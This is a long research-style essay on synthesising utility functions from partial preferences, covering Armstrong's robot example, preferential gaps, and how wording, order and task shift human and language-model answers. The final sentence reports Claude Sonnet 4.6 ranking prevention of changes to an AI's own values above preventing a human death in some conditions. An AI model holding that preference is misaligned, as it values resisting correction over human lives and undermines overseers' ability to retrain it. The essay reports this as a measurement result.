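The bins-only meta-preference reduces two weights to zero: the preference for the floor over the belt and the dislike of movement to the right. All the belt utilities then disappear, including the odd ones for bleggs. Armstrong notes that this may seem surprising, because the belt utilities spanned a range larger than the meta-preference's weight. It happens because the meta-preference acts on each weight separately, and both weights were small. Four steps along the belt can add up to a large difference in utility, but the meta-preference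 has to cancel only the weight of a single step.

This is convenient for the robot but could be harmful for a person. Someone might have a hundred minor fondnesses that together make up much of what they enjoy, and a moderate wish for their values to be simple. If that wish outweighs each fondness taken separately, it could erase all of them. Armstrong wants to avoid such losses, but this part of his procedure makes them easier to incur.

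The robot can also have meta-preferences about the procedure, such as wanting each weight reduced by its standard deviation before the weights are combined. Armstrong calculates the utility function both ways and mixes the two results in proportions that depend on the weight of the meta-preference relative to a default weight for the standard procedure. He stresses that the outcome depends heavily on this default, which the designer has to choose because the robot's answers don't contain it.

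### A second robot and unfamiliar objects

Armstrong extends the example to preferences about who does the sorting. Suppose two robots are in the room. Before they start, the first robot cares equally about objects it sorts and objects the other sorts. Halfway through, it turns out to care mainly about its own sorting until it has achieved as much as the other robot. After that, it doesn't mind who does the work.

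This pattern, which no fixed pair of weights can express, follows if the robot's utility is the smaller of its own total and the average of both totals. With totals of 5 for itself and 10 for the other robot, the smaller number is its own 5, so only its own work raises its utility. With the totals reversed, the smaller number is the average, 7.5, which either robot can raise. Armstrong uses a smoothed version of this minimum, assuming that the robot's answers would not change so abruptly.

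The synthesis then has to use either the robot's initial opinion or its later one. If the robot has a strong meta-preference for its future opinion, but wrongly expects that opinion to match its present one, Armstrong would use the opinion it will actually have. Whoever runs the procedure therefore has to predict the robot's future opinion better than the robot can.

The answers also don't cover purple cubes. The robot could ignore them, treat them as rubes with a smaller reward, or use one of the two spare bins for objects that are partly rube and partly blegg. The choice depends on how the learning algorithm extends the concepts, on default rules, or on further meta-preferences. A purple icosahedron is even harder to classify, because its colour is halfway between red and blue and its shape is somewhere between a ball and a cube. This robot pays more attention to sharp edges than to the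 rest of the shape, so it counts the icosahedron as closer to a rube. Another robot with the same preferences might count it as a blegg.

Finally, objects arrive that look like neither rubes nor bleggs. Some are alive, some float, and some change shape as they move. The robot can press a button to stop them. If it cares only about the bins, it can ignore these objects and has no use for the button. But if it still dislikes rubes leaving the room on the belt, each strange object might count as a rube and lower its utility, so a cautious robot may press the button. Its attitude to unfamiliar objects therefore depends on whether the bins-only meta-preference removed its dislike of rubes leaving on the belt, which had a weight of 2.

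### What the example takes for granted

Armstrong looked for a real machine-learning agent with overlapping, slightly contradictory models and couldn't find a suitable one, so he invented the robot and its answers. The example therefore shows that the calculation can be carried out, but not that a real agent's answers would be this orderly. He also assumes the researcher already knows what "rube", "floor" and "bin" refer to inside the robot. For a person, this would mean identifying such concepts in a brain.

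The largest assumption is that machine learning can group the phrasings correctly. It has to recognise that two differently worded questions are about the same preference, that the differences between the answers are noise, and that one floor tile is as good as another. Armstrong acknowledges that he added this noise himself and then declared that an algorithm would label it as noise. In the case of the cinema-goer whose two friends had quarrelled, an algorithm that treated the difference between answers as noise would have averaged two clear preferences into one.

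A commenter on the post raised the related problem that people may not realise how inconsistently they use a single scale. If a person's answers compress large differences into a narrow range, the fit will reproduce that distortion, perhaps with no sign of inconsistency. The commenter wanted the model of the person to learn about such errors from evidence other than survey answers. Armstrong said that working through the example had made him think there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

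### Should the result be a single utility function?

Armstrong defends the utility function on practical grounds. He expects human preferences to become fixed in the near future, as AI grows more powerful. Preferences that don't form a utility function tend to change when an agent can modify itself, and he would rather start with a stable synthesis than let an unstable one change until it happens to become stable. Utility functions are also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

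In the 2019 discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a commenter said that nothing can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so approximating them with a utility function may be a "reasonable compromise". Another participant worried about which preferences the compromise would preserve. He loves his children and only likes chocolate, but he almost always wants chocolate and sometimes doesn't want his children around. He thought an AI should respect the stronger but less consistent preference, but he didn't know how to state a general rule that would ensure this. Using mean weights partly addresses the problem, because a preference that varies a lot can still have a large average weight.

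The more serious objection concerns missing preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which lists Armstrong's work among attempts to learn the correct utility function, argues that people have preferential gaps, where they prefer neither of two options but don't regard them as equally good. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If someone regarded the two as equally good, an extra £100 for staying would make them prefer to stay. For most people it wouldn't. A pair of numbers can't represent this gap, because equal numbers would mean the person is indifferent and different numbers would mean they prefer one option.

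The way researchers collect answers can conceal such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual practice of making people choose between two options without letting them say they can't compare them. It argues that when someone has several competing utilities, researchers must stop assuming that every pair of options has a ranking. A researcher could look for gaps by offering money for choosing one option and raising the amount. A small sum will sway someone who is merely indifferent, while someone with a gap will remain undecided over a wide range of sums.

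*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that an AI with a complete utility function might steer people towards outcomes they haven't formed a preference about. For example, it might influence someone's choice of career because its utility function ranks the careers and the person doesn't. The blegg at the left end of the belt is a harmless example. The robot had no opinion about it, and the default rule supplied one that could affect the robot's actions.

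Armstrong's stability argument answers this objection only if an agent with gaps in its preferences would be unstable. Suppose someone has no preference between moving and staying, whether or not staying comes with the £100. They could trade staying with the £100 for moving, then trade moving for staying without it, and end up £100 poorer. Such arguments, known as money pumps, suggest that a sensible agent would fill its gaps. The post *why not subagents* therefore claimed that systems with incomplete preferences tend to make commitments that complete them.

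A reply to the post pointed out that this considers only one decision rule, under which the agent refuses any trade that is worse by even one of its standards. Other rules avoid the loss without adding the missing preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes one in which the agent never accepts an option worse than something it has already turned down. Someone who follows this rule can give up the option of staying with £100 and move, but will then refuse to return without the money, even though they still have no general preference between the two countries.

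Armstrong's argument is therefore stronger against loops than against gaps. The dessert loop is unstable, and making the three desserts equal is a fair solution. Gaps can be stable, so the researcher has less reason to fill them. The researcher could instead minimise the energy within each linked group and leave the groups uncompared. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends representations that allow this, including utilities with several components, utilities that are ranges of numbers, and the conditional preference networks described earlier. An AI using them would still need a rule for choosing between options that its owner can't rank. It could ask the owner, but that takes time and may create the missing preference, so Armstrong's default remains attractive when the AI has to act at once.

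## How far people's answers depend on the wording

Armstrong made up the robot's answers, so he knew which differences between them were noise. A researcher who questions a real person has to work this out. In Armstrong's violin example, the prices vary with the time of day and with whether the violin is described, accurately, as "handmade". The person may value handmade things, or the word may only give them a brief pleasant feeling. Armstrong would use the person's meta-preferences to decide which it is and whether their morning, midday or evening self represents them best.

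One or two answers about the violin are too few to reveal these patterns, so Armstrong would learn them from the prices the person gives for other objects. He assumes that people don't value each new object from scratch, with separate quirks for each.

Suppose a researcher has seen someone price lamps, books and chairs. Evening prices were 25% above the person's usual level, and the word "handmade" added another 10%. The researcher asks about the violin once, in the evening, and calls it handmade. The person answers £8.25. Dividing by 1.25 and then by 1.1 gives £6. If the person has a settled liking for handmade things, only the evening correction is appropriate, and the price is £6.60. The habits may also be irregular. If the evening increase varies from 5% to 45% between objects, the price after both corrections could be anywhere from £5.17 to £7.14.

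This kind of correction suits wording effects that are about the same size across topics. It can't remove random error, which has no pattern, and it shouldn't remove real changes of mind. Experiments on people have found all three, in very different amounts.

### Describing an outcome as a gain or a loss

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Most of the 152 students who read this version chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes described by how many people would die, so that saving 200 became losing 400. Most of them preferred the gamble.

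In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% gambled when the first question they saw was about deaths, and 32% when it was about lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%.

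Each person's first answer came from only one version, so these figures give only a range for how many people would have answered differently with the other wording. Among the philosophers, it was at least 47%, the gap between 79% and 32%, but it could be as high as 89% if the wording pushed some people one way and some the other. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers should give both versions to the same people. They did so for four kinds of moral framing and concluded that the results strengthened the case against relying on some moral judgements.

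The effect is systematic, since random error would not favour gambling in one version and caution in the other. It is also regular enough to make a correction possible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no detectable difference in its size between a disease scenario and a nuclear accident scenario. But a correction that works for a group may be of little use for one person. If a philosopher chooses to gamble in the version about deaths, there is at least a 59% chance that they would have chosen the certain programme in the other version, so the researcher knows that the answer is unreliable but not what to replace it with.

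Another possibility is that readers understand the two versions differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss Mandel's suggestion that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version, and the answers don't conflict. Similarly, the buyer choosing between two identical laptops at different prices infers a difference that the question doesn't mention. If this were the whole explanation, people should read the words the same way each time. But those who had just answered a similar problem with the opposite wording were closer to an even split. Experts on framing, who presumably knew what the numbers were supposed to mean, should also have shown a smaller effect, but they didn't.

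The shift towards an even split casts some doubt on Armstrong's rule that only first answers count, because the first answers in this experiment depended most on the wording.

### Choosing and pricing

A researcher can also ask for a price instead of a choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, so both were worth about $3.95 on average. Students chose a bet from each pair, and later saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each.

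In the first experiment, 173 students chose the safer bet in 51% of pairs but priced it higher in only 12%. Of these students, 127 (73%) later priced the other bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

| Experiment | Choice and price agreed | Chose the safer bet, priced the other higher | Chose the bigger prize, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 54% | 43% | 3% |
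| 66 students, highest buying price, imaginary bets | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 14 students, lowest selling price, bets played for money | 63% | 32% | 5% |

Agreement of 54% sounds like carelessness, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether errors alone could explain it. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet in a share p of cases, and that they sometimes make mistakes both in choosing and in pricing. Let a be the share of pairs in which choice and price both favour the safer bet, and d the share in which both favour the bigger prize. Let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Whatever the two error rates are, the model implies that

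p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left-hand side has a maximum of 0.25, when p is one half. The first experiment gives about 0.29, and the other two also give more than 0.25, so no value of p fits any of them.

The students were not indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average rating was 3.10 when they chose the safer bet and later reversed, and 3.06 when they chose it and their prices agreed with the choice. These ratings count against another explanation for the pattern, because indifferent students who chose at random could also produce far more reversals of one kind than the other if they consistently put a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize.

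Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually by too little, whereas people comparing two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the prize in the riskier bet compared with the safer one, the more students gave it the higher price (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference had no effect on which bet they chose (−0.03). The amount people could lose strongly affected choices but not prices.

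Answers also depend on whether people are asked for a buying price or a selling price. Selling prices for the riskier bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while buying prices averaged slightly less than they were worth. The two experiments used different bets, so the wording may not account for the whole difference, but it would explain why reversals were less common in the second experiment, which asked for buying prices.

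A researcher who asked only for prices or only for choices could easily miss the problem, and repeating the question would only make them more confident. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student from the third experiment for half an hour. He chose between the same two bets three times and picked the safer one each time. He also priced each bet three times, giving 400 points each time for the safer bet and 500, 650 and 550 for the other. A researcher with only his prices would record a preference for the riskier bet, with a mean weight of 167 points and a standard deviation of 76, while one with only his choices would record a perfectly consistent preference for the safer bet.

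This complicates using choices to find the direction of a preference and reported strengths to find its weight, because with these bets the reported strengths imply the opposite preference from the choices. The students disagreed about which answer to keep. In the third experiment, 11 of the 14 made reversals, and the experimenter tried to talk them out of these. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after seeing how someone could exploit them by selling them the riskier bet at their own price, swapping it for the safer one, and buying that back for less. The other two insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt.

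Preference reversals are easy to reproduce. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists Grether and Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate reversals, or at least make them much rarer, but the reversals persisted, according to Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017). *Preference Reversals* (2010) also notes that incentives changed the overall rate very little in the early experiments.

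Loomes and Pogrebna examined whether the preferences themselves might form a loop, which would be a more serious problem for Armstrong. Someone might prefer the riskier bet to $5, prefer $5 to the safer bet, and prefer the safer bet to the riskier one. This person would be reporting their preferences accurately if they priced the riskier bet above $5 and the safer one below it, but no utility function could fit those preferences.

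To test this, Loomes and Pogrebna avoided asking for prices. They had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various certain amounts, and inferred the bet's value from how often they chose it. These values mostly ranked the bets in the same order as the direct choices did, and the few reversals that remained were small. When the same people stated prices directly, the usual reversals returned strongly. People's choices varied from one occasion to the next, but they mostly satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if someone picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also pick x over z at least half the time.

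So choices are fairly consistent with other choices, and prices with other prices, but the two methods produce different rankings. Collins and James (2015) similarly attribute reversals to both the response method and some randomness in people's choices. The effect of asking for a price also seems less regular than the effect of framing. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people overvalued all the bets, whereas in earlier experiments they overvalued the riskier ones and undervalued the safer ones. A correction learned from one set of bets might therefore be wrong for another.

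Practice can bring people's bids into line with their choices. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) had people bid for bets in an auction. After five rounds, their bids generally agreed with their choices, and reversals in the expected direction were no more common than reversals in the opposite direction. People who stated prices on their own started with similar results but had different ones by the fifth round. The auction may have taught people what the bets were worth to them. But the bids of the students who bid to listen to an unpleasant noise also converged, and different groups settled on very different prices. Agreement between a person's bids and choices is stronger evidence than agreement between bidders, but it still doesn't show that people would reach the same values from another starting point.

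### Which question comes first

People's answers to an identically worded question can depend on the question before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this with three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into its path. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

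| Scenario | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People seem to have moved their second rating towards their first. Ratings of Switch moved the most, from the good side of neutral to slightly bad. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases: 24% gave Switch and Push the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. At least 21% of people would therefore have reached a different conclusion if the questions had come in the other order.

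People can reasonably change their view of a case after considering a similar one. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that Switch also kills one person to save five, and decide that the two are equally bad. But someone who sees Switch first could make the same comparison after reading Push, so if people were weighing the two cases against each other, the order should make little difference to their final judgments. The effect therefore looks systematic, and most people would probably not endorse it if they knew about it. Correcting for it would be difficult, because the shift was three times as large for Switch as for Push.

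Philosophers were no less affected than other academics. Of those who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Respondents who said they had a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected either. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed order effects among philosophers.

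Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to reflect. These people had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Their median time on the first trolley problem was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants. Reflection changed their answers, since 39% rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't reduce the effects of order or framing. An extra 49 seconds is not much time to reconsider a moral view, so this result is weak evidence about what a week of thought would do.

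Seeing related questions side by side may improve the consistency of people's answers more than extra time does. In a 2026 experiment, people answered five pairs of questions and later reconsidered their answers. A consistent person would answer both questions in a pair the same way. People who saw the two questions together when reconsidering became more consistent than those who again saw them separately.

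The order and wording of questions can also affect which general principles people endorse. This matters because Armstrong relies on meta-preferences to resolve conflicts between particular judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether it is better or worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. In their 2012 study, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers thought it worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, but the later study found almost no difference, with 59% endorsing this principle in one order and 62% in the other.

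### Asking the same question on another day

People's answers vary somewhat even when the wording stays the same. To measure this variation, a researcher has to repeat a question after people have had time to forget their answers. Loomes and Pogrebna describe an early example from 1951, in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same gambles on up to 14 occasions over several weeks. One gamble had a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize, whose size varied. One person always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. For prizes in between, he accepted between 7% and 93% of the time, and more often as the prize rose.

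The person always gave the same answer when one option was clearly better, but his answers varied when the two were close. This looks like the kind of random error that Thurstone described, which could produce this result even if the person's preferences didn't change during those weeks.

A researcher who asks a question only twice, though, can't distinguish random error from a change of mind, because either can produce two different answers. Asking a third time helps. Suppose someone says yes with a fixed probability p each time, independently of their earlier answers. A yes followed by a no and a no followed by a yes each have probability p(1 − p). The third answer repeats the second with probability 1 − p after a change to no and p after a change to yes. Because the two changes are equally likely, half of all random changes will reverse the next time, whatever p is. If people had changed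 their minds, most would give their new answer again.

Researchers asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six moral dilemmas. Six to eight days later, the same people answered the same questions, with only the characters' names changed. They gave exactly the same rating on a seven-point scale 51% of the time. When they gave a different one, it differed by almost two points on average. About half of these changes were only in how strongly people felt, so they kept the same overall verdict 75% of the time. In 14% of all cases they moved from one side of the scale to the other, and in the remaining 11% they moved to or from the neutral midpoint.

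The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. If the remaining variation is random, about two-thirds of the variation in a single week's ratings comes from lasting differences between people, and one-third is specific to that week. Other questionnaires about morality have similar correlations, so the dilemmas don't seem unusually hard to answer consistently.

When 241 of these people answered a third time, those who had changed their verdict on a dilemma were much more likely to change it again than those who hadn't. Random error would produce this pattern, since half of all random changes reverse. One would expect the opposite if people had thought the matter through and reached a new conclusion. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one scenario after thinking about it or discussing it, but these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People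 who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their answers.

Real changes of mind therefore seem to explain only a small part of the instability. Some of the rest may come from changes in tiredness, mood or surroundings rather than chance. A researcher who asks only once a week can't separate these effects from chance. This may not matter much for estimating a weight, as long as the researcher asks on several days.

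### Deciding who gets a kidney

Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. People changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time. Their studies each had fewer than 50 people, so Keswani, Cousins and colleagues carried out a larger one, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025).

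Each patient description listed eight features, such as number of children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session. The order of the features and the position of the patients varied at random, which made the repeated pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they departed from their own most common answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

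These percentages make people's answers look more consistent than they are. Someone who departs from their usual answer 10% of the time will give different answers 18% of the time when asked the same question twice. Keswani and colleagues also define the usual answer as whichever one the person gave more often, so someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would still match their usual answer 66% of the time on average.

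Answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less stable when the features were evenly divided, with two or four on each side. People also changed their answers more if they took many features into account. Keswani and colleagues didn't test single-change comparisons, which involve no trade-offs, but if the trend continues, people should answer them at least as consistently as the easiest pairs in the study.

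To look for real changes of mind, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also grouped people by how stable their answers and models were. The largest group was the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, and the importance these people gave to different features appeared to shift more and more over time.

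That last result is weaker evidence of changing preferences than it looks, because the measure of shift adds up the squared changes from each session to the next and so can never go down. A person with constant values and noisy answers would also seem to drift further with every session, since a model fitted to 60 noisy answers comes out a little different each time. Keswani and colleagues found better evidence when they trained a model on one session and used it to predict that person's later answers. Its error rate for this group rose with time in three of the four cases they tested. Constant random error would make the error rate higher from the start, but wouldn't make it rise over time. At least some of these people's preferences therefore seem to have changed within two weeks.

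People whose answers to the repeated pairs were stable also changed, but differently: over the sessions, they relied more on the features that mattered most to them and less on the rest. They may have been working out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better evidence of their values. They may equally have been getting tired of reading about eight features for each of 120 patients a session, which would be a reason to trust the earlier answers. Both explanations predict the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

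## How far language models' answers depend on the wording

A language model starts each new conversation in the same state and with no record of the others, so a researcher can ask it thousands of questions, each as if it were the first. The researcher can therefore measure much of Armstrong's map from questions to first answers, which isn't possible with a person.

Asking each question in a new conversation rules out memory, mood and tiredness as reasons for a model's answers to vary. The answers can still vary with the wording, the order of the options, any text around the question, and a random element in how the model generates its reply. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same text. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which examines how the method of questioning affects the values that models report, uses a temperature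 of zero and concludes that its results reflect the models' real tendencies and not noise. This setting removes the noise from random generation but not the effect of the wording. To address the wording, *Mind the Gap* uses five templates.

### Choices between 500 outcomes

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, and in most experiments they asked each version ten times at a temperature of 1. They fitted a Thurstone model to some of the choices and used it to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger language models.

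They also looked for loops in the models' preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three outcomes allow three comparisons and eight patterns of answers, two of which are loops, so a model that chose at random in each comparison would produce a loop 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models' answers are arbitrary.

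However, loops are easy to avoid with these outcomes, which include an asteroid devastating the Earth, a 10% fall in global poverty, a job as a fry cook at McDonald's, and a free kayak. An agent that only sorted them into terrible, trivial and wonderful would seldom contradict itself. Most of the pairs also compare whole scenarios rather than a single change, so a choice between them doesn't isolate any one partial preference.

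The exceptions are outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as receiving $10 or $500,000. For N units of some good, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities often fit the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

so each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount, 0.69a. By comparing the curves for different goods, they calculated exchange rates. One of these implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

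For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities were highly correlated across superficially different versions of the questions. The questions were asked in seven languages, with typing errors and odd capitalisation, with different phrasings and option labels, and after long extracts from software engineering logs.

Two wordings can give highly correlated utilities across hundreds of very different outcomes but rank many pairs of similar outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts each utility at random with a variance of 0.1. The correlation between two wordings is then 1/1.1, or 0.91. But if the true utilities of two outcomes differ by 0.3, the shift in the gap between them has a standard deviation of √0.2, or 0.45, so about a quarter of wordings will reverse their order. Many comparisons between outcomes that differ by a single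 change involve gaps this small.

### Models that always pick the same letter

For some pairs, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". If a model answers "A" all twenty times, ten in each order, outcome x is chosen all ten times it comes first and never when it comes second. That makes 50% overall, about the same as if the model chose at random.

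Mazeika and colleagues argue in an appendix that a model with no preference between two options can't say so when it must choose, so it picks the same letter in either order. Averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices, as one would expect if these answers expressed indifference. Larger models, which had more definite preferences, gave such answers less often. When GPT-4o chose between a car and money, it picked "A" in both orders at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000.

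A bias towards one letter would produce the same results if it were strong enough to override weak preferences. A model that picks A unless B is better by more than 1 unit of utility will answer "A" in both orders whenever the gap is smaller than 1, so averaging records a gap of 0.9 as indifference. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could vary the money in small steps, as in the test for preferential gaps. Another $100 should sway an indifferent model, while a model with a bias or a preferential gap will keep answering "A" over a wide range of sums. The three published sums are too far apart to show which explanation is right.

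*Mind the Gap* avoids some of this guesswork by letting the model answer that it prefers the options equally, or that the choice depends or it can't decide.

Later results suggest that models don't always show indifference by choosing one fixed letter. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of names, numbers and fictional cities. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two names 82% of the time. A model that chooses the same name in both orders picks the first-listed name only half the time, so Haiku must have picked whichever name came first in both orders for at least 64% of pairs. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no order effect for names, at 51%, but picked the first city only 39% of the time. The order effect therefore depends on the subject as well as the model, so researchers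 can't use a measurement from one set of questions to correct the answers to another.

### Fifty wordings of one question

Blumer and colleagues started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it until they had fifty versions. For each subject, every model compared 200 pairs in both orders and with all fifty wordings, making 20,000 comparisons. The researchers chose mostly smaller models to save money.

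Some preferences were clear in all five models when the answers to all fifty wordings were combined.

| Feature | How often the option with more of the feature won, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Higher number | 70% to 79% |
| Prime number | 60% to 73% |
| Name starting with a vowel | 60% to 76% |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 65% to 75% |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 34% to 42% |
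| Name with more soft "bouba" sounds | 53% to 62% |

They then split the variation in win rates into parts due to the wording, the pair of items, and noise. The table gives the part due to the wording.

| Model | Numbers | Names | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.5% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.6% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 4.5% | 7.2% | not reported |
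| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the effect of wording on numbers and names was too small to distinguish from chance. In all the other cases it was statistically significant.

Most of the variation is noise in individual choices, which makes these shares look small. Repeating a question removes that noise but not the effect of the wording. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on numbers, the wording component has a variance of 0.010, or a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the true win rate is 60%, a single wording could easily give anything from 40% to 80%, however often the researcher repeats it. Averaging over all fifty wordings reduces that margin from about 20 points to about 3.

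When one paraphrase asked "which one would you put first?", the models overwhelmingly chose the name or city that came first in the alphabet. This is a question about sorting, and someone checking the list beforehand might have removed it. Other differences are harder to foresee. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also produced unusual answers, for no obvious reason. Commands like this one seemed to favour the first option, while questions with a phrase inserted in the middle may have favoured the second.

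The sorting question also shows why consistency is a poor guide to which wording is best. For each wording, Blumer and colleagues found the ranking that best fit the answers, then counted the answers that contradicted it. For numbers, the sorting question was the most consistent, with 0.2% of answers contradicting the ranking, compared with about a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" A researcher who kept the most consistent wording would have chosen a question about numerical order over one about preferences.

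Automatic paraphrasing can also fail when the model isn't given a question's answer options. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a survey item that was an incomplete sentence without its options. When GPT-5.6-Sol was given only that text, it misread the question and wrote five versions that nobody could answer with the original options. When it was given the options too, all five versions were usable.

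### Evidence that wording matters little

Not every test finds an effect. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked models which of two countries had better vibes, cooler people, a longer life expectancy and so on. Paraphrasing the questions significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 3 of 30 cases. At a 5% threshold, one or two would be expected by chance, and the probability of three or more is 19% if the tests are independent. Changing the sampling temperature made a significant difference in 8 of 150 cases, about the 7.5 expected by chance.

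The two studies may disagree for several reasons. Llama could reason at some length before it answered, and the other study used fifty wordings, enough to detect fairly small effects. The test that Trhlik and colleagues used also leaves out the roughly one-fifth of choices that changed with the order of the options. Those are probably the closest comparisons, where a change of wording would matter most. Their result is good evidence that paraphrasing rarely reverses a definite preference, but it is less informative about weak ones.

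Small effects of wording can also add up. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a political questionnaire with their answers to a paraphrased version. Individual answers agreed about 92% to 94% of the time, but the English economic scores of four models moved by between 0.9 and 2.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10. GPT-3.5's economic scores differed between languages by 2.1 points on the original version, and this difference disappeared on the paraphrased version.

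Even if rewording changes few individual answers, it can change the total a lot if the changes go in the same direction. Suppose 8 answers out of 100 change. If each change is equally likely to go left or right, most will cancel out, leaving a net change of about 3, but if they all go left, the net change is 8. The same problem affects a utility function, because the utility of an outcome with many features depends on a sum of many weights. If the researcher measures all the weights with one template that favours one kind of answer, the errors will add up.

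### Changing the task around the question

Trhlik and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's answers change with the task it is doing. They had five models answer the same questions while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices between countries in 22 of 60 cases, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing.

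They also repeated the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues using every possible pair of 50 outcomes. The rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks, and the changes were largest among similar outcomes, such as deaths in different parts of the world. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or design above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other tasks.

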